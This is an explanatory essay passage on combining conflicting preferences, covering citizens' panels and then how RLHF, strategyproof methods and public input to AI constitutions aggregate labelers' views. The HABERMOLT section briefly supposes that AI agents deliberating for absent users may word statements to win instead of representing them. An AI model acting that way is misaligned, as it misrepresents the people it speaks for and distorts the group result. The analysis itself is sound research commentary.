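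The briefing can be just as influential. In 2007 the British government held deliberative events on whether to allow new nuclear power stations. Greenpeace complained about the briefing material, and the market research industry's standards board ruled in 2008 that some of it was inaccurate, misleading or unbalanced and risked leading participants towards a particular answer.

Many organisers therefore invite rival interest groups to join a steering committee that approves the experts and the briefing. Each side can then catch the other's omissions. But this also gives lobbies a place inside the process, and a group can damage the panel's credibility by leaving. The campaign group Extinction Rebellion Scotland quit the committee for Scotland's Climate Assembly in 2020, shortly before the first meeting, because it thought the government had too much influence. Its departure doesn't prove that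 the process was biased, but outsiders couldn't easily tell. Publishing the names of the experts each group proposed, and the reasons for rejecting any of them, would have helped outsiders judge.

Members also influence each other. In a US event with 617 participants in 116 small groups, Goyal and colleagues found that groups moved further towards a proposal when more of the comments supported it, particularly when speakers gave reasons. People who had said nothing on the topic moved too, though slightly less. The study is observational, so the comments may partly reflect changes that were already under way. If the comments do affect views, a few confident speakers can change the views of a whole group. Moderators try to prevent this by encouraging quieter members to speak, and assigning people to groups at random limits how many people any one speaker can reach.

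Participants may also hide what they know. Suppose three members each know of one study on a proposed change. Member A wants the change if at least two studies favour it, but A's own study does not. A doesn't know whether both colleagues are cautious and want three favourable studies, or eager and want only one. If A falsely claims to have a favourable study, cautious colleagues whose own studies are both favourable will back the change, as A hopes. But the lie can backfire with eager colleagues, who might back the change on A's claim alone.

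If the change needs unanimous support, A can then vote against it, so A loses nothing by lying. Under majority rule, the two eager colleagues would outvote A, which gives A a reason to be honest. David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen proved in 2006 that unanimity supports a fully honest exchange only if everybody knows that all members always want the same thing. Majority rule can support one under weaker conditions. Insisting on consensus to encourage open discussion may therefore discourage it. Goyal and colleagues also mention a model by Adam Meirowitz in which small groups share information truthfully but larger ones may not. The problem is probably milder on a panel chosen by lot, whose members have little private evidence, than on a committee of surgeons who know their own hospitals' results.

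### AI moderators, summaries and stand-ins

The polls that Goyal and colleagues studied had no human moderators. Software kept a visible queue, limited each speaker to 45 seconds, and let the group vote to move on. Earlier research they cite found that participants in such online discussions were as satisfied, and shared speaking time as equally, as people who met in person. A timer leaves less room for favouritism than a human chair, but it can't detect when a speaker misleads the group.

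In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, a language model system that reads participants' opinions and drafts a statement that the whole group might accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. The groups had at most five members, who could easily check whether the statement reflected their views.

That gets harder as the number of contributions grows. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 raise its effects on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might fold those 200 into a general heading such as "community impact" or drop them. Software that tailors the briefing to each person's education could also give members of the same panel different facts. Public bodies often lack the staff to check these tools, and Weinberg notes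 that no international standard exists for certifying them. A panel that sets weights can avoid part of the problem, because a published formula can combine the numbers without a summary. The risk remains in the briefing and in reports of what other groups said, so members should be able to see how the software classified their comments.

A more radical idea is to let AI agents deliberate for people who are absent. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a public website where agents interview their users, write opinions for them and rank possible group statements. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled each other more than those based on a fresh interview about the topic (average similarity 0.745 versus 0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, and similar wording can express views that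 people really share. But longer records of a user's views didn't make the opinions more distinctive, which suggests that the views came partly from the models. The agents also vote on candidate statements that they write themselves, so an agent may word a statement to win rather than to represent its user. If thousands of such agents reported weights, the result might look like broad agreement when it mostly reflected what a few models tend to write.

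### Too small, too unstable and too easy to ignore?

A panel of 100 is a small sample. If people's ideal weights for a criterion have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average weight from 100 randomly chosen people will be within about 0.03 of the population's average 95% of the time. With 25 people, the margin is about 0.06. In the British example, moving 0.07 of weight was enough to change the winner. The true margin is wider, because volunteers aren't a random sample and members who talk to each other don't reach independent conclusions. Organisers can run two or more panels separately and compare the results. If the panels disagree about which option wins, the decision is too close to settle using the weights.

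Dropouts make the sample smaller and less representative. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, and people with little education or less permanent housing left more often than others. Organisers often keep alternates ready, but some choose them by duplicating the panel or guessing who will leave. Assos and colleagues use data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of leaving, then pick the alternates who would best restore the quotas. In tests on real data, this gave better representation with fewer alternates.

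Those estimates can be wrong, for instance when bad weather keeps many people away. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, choose panels that should stay representative even if the estimates are wrong. They found that greatly overestimating these errors tends to do more harm than underestimating them, and that requiring more equal chances of selection makes the final panel fit the quotas less well.

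Replacements also need supervision. In 2018 Ireland's Citizens' Assembly discovered that a recruiter had filled seven places through personal contacts instead of at random.

A more basic objection is that nobody elected the panel. Members can't lose their seats for a bad decision, and the people who weren't chosen never agreed to let them decide. *Democracy Journal* notes that participants in the poll it observed didn't vote at the end, because no political authority was waiting for their judgment. The usual reply is to have the panel advise and let somebody else decide. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* describes panels with roles ranging from purely advisory to making binding decisions. If a panel only advises, elected politicians remain responsible for the decision but can ignore the advice.

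Advisory panels have had mixed results. Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* recounts that Irish politicians had long avoided dealing with the constitutional ban on abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legal abortion, and voters repealed the ban in 2018 with 66% in favour. The assembly probably helped to break the deadlock, though public opinion had already been moving. In British Columbia, an assembly proposed a new voting system in 2004, which won 57.7% of the vote in a referendum but fell short of the 60% the government required. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to pass on a climate convention's proposals "without filter", but in 2021 its members rated the government's treatment of the proposals 3.3 out of 10.

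A referendum can give a recommendation the mandate that the panel lacks, but few voters would turn out to vote on the weights in an organ allocation score. For such technical decisions, the law could set a date by which the responsible body must either adopt the panel's weights or publish its reasons for departing from them. If such a rule had covered the lung score in 2025, OPTN's Board could still have raised the weight on placement efficiency, but it would have had to explain why to the people whose advice it was rejecting.

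## How do AI developers combine conflicting human preferences, and can that be manipulated?

AI developers also have to combine the views of people who disagree. To train a chatbot, they ask people to compare its answers, and some of these labelers prefer a cautious answer where others prefer a blunt one. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns the comparisons into a single score for each answer. This makes RLHF an aggregation rule, though developers have often treated disagreement between labelers as noise. Some companies have also asked members of the public which principles their models should follow.

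### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and labelers compare them two at a time.
2. The developer fits a reward function r, which gives each answer a score. The standard assumption is that a labeler prefers answer y to answer z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means 73%.
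3. The developer trains the model to give answers with higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain which voting rule this resembles. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random labeler prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. If the developer had unlimited comparisons and could give every answer any reward, the rewards would rank the answers exactly by Borda score. The reason is that the best-fitting rewards satisfy, for every answer y,

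Borda(y) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the alternatives z

The left side is how often labelers prefer y, and the right side is how often the reward function predicts they will. The right side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Suppose 70 of 100 labelers rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 30 rank them B, C, A. The model then produces a paraphrase of C, and labelers split evenly between C and the paraphrase.

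| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Borda score with the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 70% | **0.70** | 0.70 |
| B | 30% | – | 100% | 0.65 | **0.77** |
| C | 30% | 0% | – | 0.15 | 0.27 |

A wins at first, but adding a paraphrase of C puts B ahead, although nobody has changed their mind and hardly anyone wants C. B gains because it beats C every time and now has two versions of C to beat. This is the same weakness that let one voter change a Borda result by moving a losing candidate, and it resembles splitting a criterion to raise its weight. The weakness matters more for chatbots than for elections because language models often produce many versions of the same answer.

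Once the paraphrase is included, A's supporters can also make A win again by misreporting their preferences. If 11 of them falsely claim to prefer both versions of C to B, B's score falls to 0.69 and A wins.

The third training step can magnify small differences in the rewards, so a minor error in them can have a large effect on what the model tells people. In the original example, the fitted rewards for A and B differ by only about 0.16. Suppose the model was equally likely to give either answer before training. With a strong penalty for changing its behaviour, it might choose A 54% of the time. If the penalty is 20 times weaker, it chooses A 96% of the time.

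### Can better rules fix this?

One remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble others. Halpern and colleagues describe a method by Ariel Procaccia and others that represents all possible answers as points in a space and weights each candidate by the share of the space closest to it. If C and its paraphrase each count half, B's score drops back to 0.65 and A wins. The method provably limits the effect of near-duplicates, but the developer still has to decide how to measure similarity. A computer might classify two answers as near-duplicates even though a single "not" gives them opposite meanings.

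Many developers instead take the majority view on each pair before fitting the rewards. This ranks answers by the number of pairwise comparisons they win, so A wins with or without the paraphrase. But a 51% majority then counts as much as a unanimous vote.

A third approach, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use rewards. It trains the model so that labelers would prefer its answers to any rival model's at least half the time on average. In the example, the trained model always chooses A. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the model mixes several answers. Among methods that get one anonymous comparison from each labeler, this approach has the best possible worst-case guarantee for total welfare, up to small terms. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect it, but adding near-copies can.

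In practice, reward functions also have to score answers that no labeler has seen, so they can't give every answer a separate reward. Like the majority-based rules that had to fit a linear score, standard training can then overrule a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can happen when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so training can get the unanimous pair wrong if that fits the others better.

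### What one strategic labeler can do

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study methods that estimate each labeler's preferences separately and then combine them. They assume each labeler values an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Unlike the weight vectors in earlier sections, these weights can be negative and don't have to add up to 1.

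In their simplest example, labeler 1 cares only about the first of two features and labeler 2 only about the second:

| | Answer a: features (0.5, 0.5) | Answer b: features (0.75, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, true weights (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2, true weights (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | **1** | 0.75 |
| Total if labeler 1 reports (1, −1) | 0.5 | **0.75** |

By pretending to dislike the feature that labeler 2 wants, labeler 1 gets answer b.

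A false report can do much more damage. Suppose ten labelers care only about feature 1, with a weight of 0.1 each, and an eleventh cares only about feature 2, with a weight of 1. Answer a has 0.99 of feature 1. Answer b has 0.01 of feature 2 and 1 of feature 3, which nobody cares about. Total welfare is 0.99 under a and 0.01 under b. If the eleventh labeler claims to care only about feature 3, with a weight of 1, b's total welfare appears to be 1 and b wins. The false report gains that labeler 0.01 and reduces total welfare from 0.99 to 0.01.

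Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this can happen under an existing method called Pessimistic Social Welfare. They also show that a labeler can manipulate a second method, which protects the worst-off labeler. The extreme example works because the liar claims to care ten times as much as anyone else. If the developer scaled everyone's weights to the same length, *a* would win easily, but the method would ignore real differences in how much people care.

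### Why strategyproof training can be so costly

Could a developer simply use a strategyproof method? Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labelers, any such method can produce as little as 1/k of the highest possible total welfare. Their proof turns training into an election. Suppose each labeler values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and every other answer at almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, there are only two possibilities:

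- The method always follows the same labeler. Suppose everyone else ranks that person's favourite last, and they all have the same favourite, which is that person's second choice. The method gets a total of about 1, when it could have had nearly k.
- The method only ever chooses between the same two answers. In some cases nobody wants either, and the total is close to 0.

Adding chance doesn't help. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them, and all share a second choice worth almost 1, with every other option worth almost nothing. Following a randomly chosen labeler gives a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would give almost 10.

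This is a worst case, and it requires that labelers can rank the answers in any order. With restrictions on what labelers can want and what the model can do, a median can work much better. The method that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose has three steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that person's comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers, for all the values within those margins.
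3. Choose the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

Suppose three labelers weight detail at 2, 1 and −3. The median is 1, which is positive, so the model gives as much detail as it can. The third labeler can't change this by reporting −100, because the median would still be 1.

The argument depends on the strong assumption that the developer can adjust each feature independently. Every feature then becomes a separate choice between more and less, and a misreport can only move the median away from what the stakeholder wants. The assumption fails in the two-answer example, where getting more of the first feature means giving up the second. It would often fail in practice too, since a more detailed answer is usually longer.

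Even under this assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights can change a median. The most a labeler can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeler. The bound on lost welfare has two parts. One falls as the number of labelers, k, grows, and the other is proportional to k/√n. If the number of labelers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing.

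The method also approaches the best total only if the median weight in a large group is close to the average. Suppose 60 labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40 give it −3. The median is 1, so the model maximises the feature even though the average is −0.6. Adding more labelers with the same mix of views wouldn't fix this.

### Choosing by impact

Wojtowicz and colleagues skip the problem of estimating preferences and ask what to do once developers know them. Their main idea is to describe a model by its average effect on each feature. For every choice the model will face, take the difference in features between the first option and the second, and multiply it by the chance that the model picks the first, minus one half. The average over all choices is the model's impact, and a person's welfare is

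welfare of person n = θn · ψ

where θn is that person's weight vector, ψ is the impact, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. Zero is the welfare the person would get if the model tossed a coin every time.

This makes the problem much simpler because welfare is a linear function of the impact, even though it depends on the model's internal parameters in a complicated way. If there are finitely many choices, the impacts a model can achieve form a convex shape with flat sides. Finding the best model is then a linear optimisation problem, which computers solve well, and a limit on harm just cuts off part of the shape.

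Suppose a system repeatedly chooses between X, which is better by 1 on criterion A, and Y, which is better by 1 on criterion B. Three people weight A and B at (0.8, 0.2), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7), so the first two prefer X and the third prefers Y.

| Rule | Chance of X | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare | 100% | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
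| The same, but nobody may lose more than 0.1 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Random dictatorship | 67% | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest total, but nobody may lose anything | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random dictatorship, which follows one person chosen by lot, is strategyproof here too. One objection to using it for organ allocation was that everyone would have to live with one person's weights for years. An AI system can avoid this by drawing a new person for each choice, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the average effect of this lottery to any desired accuracy. Drawing a new person each time seems acceptable for a chatbot's writing style, but it is harder to defend for ranking patients, since two identical cases could end differently.

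The rule can also be very bad for total welfare. If 99 people slightly prefer X and one person would suffer terribly from it, the lottery chooses X 99% of the time.

Limits on harm protect such people by raising their influence. In the second row of the table, the result is the same as if person 3 counted twice. Developers can set limits for groups in the same way, using each group's average weights. But these limits give people a reason to exaggerate. If person 3 reports (0.2, 0.8), X appears to hurt them more, so its chance falls from 75% to 67% and their true loss shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07.

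### Is ordinary RLHF strategyproof after all?

Ordinary RLHF pools all the labels without recording who gave them. Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that if the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training, its impact is the same as if it picked a random labeler for each choice and copied that person's decision. And if labelers always pick the option they truly prefer, they find that pooled RLHF is strategyproof.

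This result rests on different assumptions from the Borda example and the findings of Kleine Buening and colleagues, which it seems to contradict. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues criticise estimate how strongly each labeler cares and then choose the best answer for the group, which rewards exaggeration. Under pooled RLHF, each label is one vote between two options, and the model copies the labelers' choices in proportion. The protection against manipulation disappears when the developer pushes the model to give only the highest-reward answer, as in the Borda example, where 11 labelers could change the winner. Developers often want a model to give its best answer consistently, so the reassuring result probably describes few chatbots exactly.

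### Tests on real preferences

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their rules to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers, and trolley problems, in which someone has to decide who dies in an accident. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people, whose preferences the researchers summarised with 15 features.

For chatbot answers, maximizing total welfare, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship each left some people worse off than coin tosses would have. Limits on harm prevented this but lowered average welfare, because a small number of people had preferences that were hard to accommodate without reducing the average. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare in all four data sets. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in their strength.

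These are calculations from recorded choices, and nobody lived with the results. They also can't count a concern as a harm if the 15 features leave it out. And developers would need to know much more about each labeler than they usually do. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks exactly like a bitterly divided one. Two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, under certain assumptions.

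### Asking the public for principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the organisers sought a sample that matched US adults by age, gender, income and region. But they admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it, because others had submitted off-topic statements in a trial run.

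Participants voted on short statements, starting with 21 examples, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed statements they considered hateful, irrelevant, repetitive or technically impossible, which left 275. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups based on their votes. A statement needed broad support in both groups to enter the constitution, so either group could block it. Some participants proposed putting the common good before individual rights and others proposed the reverse, but neither proposal was included.

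Duplicate statements were a problem here too. The organisers merged similar statements, such as three about racism and sexism, so that an idea wouldn't count more just because several people had worded it differently. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better, and that it isn't sure it made the right choice.

Anthropic then trained two small models, one on the public's constitution and one on its own. The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The models were equally capable, and people found them equally helpful and harmless, but the public's model showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories. The public had no say over one of the most important weights, the weight on harmlessness relative to helpfulness. The developers reduced it because early versions of both models apologised for harmless replies.

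The exercise was research, and Anthropic kept control of the constitution for Claude, its main product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on disability rights. In January 2026 it announced a much longer constitution. Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, describes it as an 84-page document meant to teach Claude good judgement instead of fixed rules. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, speaks as one of the employees who helped write it.

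Anthropic has since consulted far more people, but on a different question. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears. Such interviews can reveal concerns the company has missed. But participants didn't vote on principles, and people who use Claude may want different things from people who avoid it.

OpenAI asked people to judge answers instead of principles. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later OpenAI survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English, and each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices.

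OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

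| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | About 1,000 Americans familiar with AI | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries |
| What they judged | Short statements of principle | Four answers to each prompt |
| How the organisers combined the views | Statements needed broad support in both opinion groups | Researchers and AI models looked for patterns in the disagreements |
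| What changed | A small research model, and later one principle for Claude | Some passages of the Model Spec |
| Who decided | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Anthropic's rule was easier to check because outsiders could see the votes and the resulting principles. OpenAI also published its data, but turning rankings into proposals required more interpretation, and OpenAI notes that it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant. The 80% figure also depends on how the AI model interpreted an often vague document.

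OpenAI had reasons to keep the final say. Participants ranked the answers to one prompt at a time and may not have considered whether a looser rule might allow large-scale political manipulation. The company also says that public input is less likely to change rules near the top of its hierarchy. Those rules work rather like constitutional constraints, except that the company writes them and can change them itself. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing more in such public feedback, but this does not commit the company to following it.

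### Has anyone manipulated the labels?

The proofs show that labelers could manipulate certain methods, but the evidence that they do is limited and indirect. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, cite studies of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform who lied about their age, experience or devices to qualify for better-paid tasks, and mention weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain. Neither example involves someone misreporting preferences to change a model's values.

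Most paid labelers probably have little reason to manipulate the results. They don't know what others will report, and one person's labels rarely matter much in a large pool. An organised group with strong views on a single topic would be a more serious threat, particularly if few labels cover that topic. The lies on Mechanical Turk also matter, because developers who want a balanced pool of labelers often have to believe what people say about themselves.

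Hao and Duan propose giving more weight to workers whose past reports turned out to be accurate, and prove that honesty is then the best strategy in their model. This works for questions such as whether a road was congested, because traffic sensors later provide the answer, but no similar measurement can show whether a chatbot should have been more blunt.

### Should social choice theory guide AI training at all?

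Developers who train one model on conflicting labels are using an aggregation rule, even if they didn't choose it deliberately. Engineers have good reason to learn social choice theory, because it shows which rule they are using and where it fails, as with the paraphrase that changed the winner. But a better rule wouldn't necessarily solve the main problem.

A chatbot often doesn't need a collective answer, because it can be blunt with one user and gentle with another, whereas a donated lung can go to only one patient. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three alternatives to a single best answer: covering the range of views people hold, adopting whichever perspective a user asks for, and giving each answer as often as the population would.

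The third can hide serious errors. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group favour a policy. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall 50% right. Personalised answers may leave people hearing only what they already believe. Some answers, such as instructions for harassing someone, affect third parties, so users' preferences alone can't decide what the model should say.

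Critics also object that preferences are the wrong starting point. Bachmann and colleagues cite work arguing that democratic control requires deliberation and continuing oversight, because people's values change and depend on context. A labeler who spends a minute comparing two answers has thought about the issue much less than a member of a citizens' assembly has. Many questions have correct answers, and a majority of labelers can be wrong about medicine or history, so developers should want accuracy on those questions rather than a fair compromise.

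Bachmann and colleagues defend social choice but accept that aggregating labels is too narrow. They argue that the public should have a say at every stage, including whether to build a system at all, which data to collect and what to optimise. They seem right about where the power lies, since in Anthropic's project the choice of participants, the removal of statements and the weight on harmlessness probably mattered at least as much as the voting rule. But most people know little about model architecture, and consulting them at every stage would be slow and give lobbies many more chances to intervene. A more realistic start would be to let the public decide a few questions on which people's values differ and a model's answers affect others. The company would announce the decision rule in advance and have to explain any departure from it.
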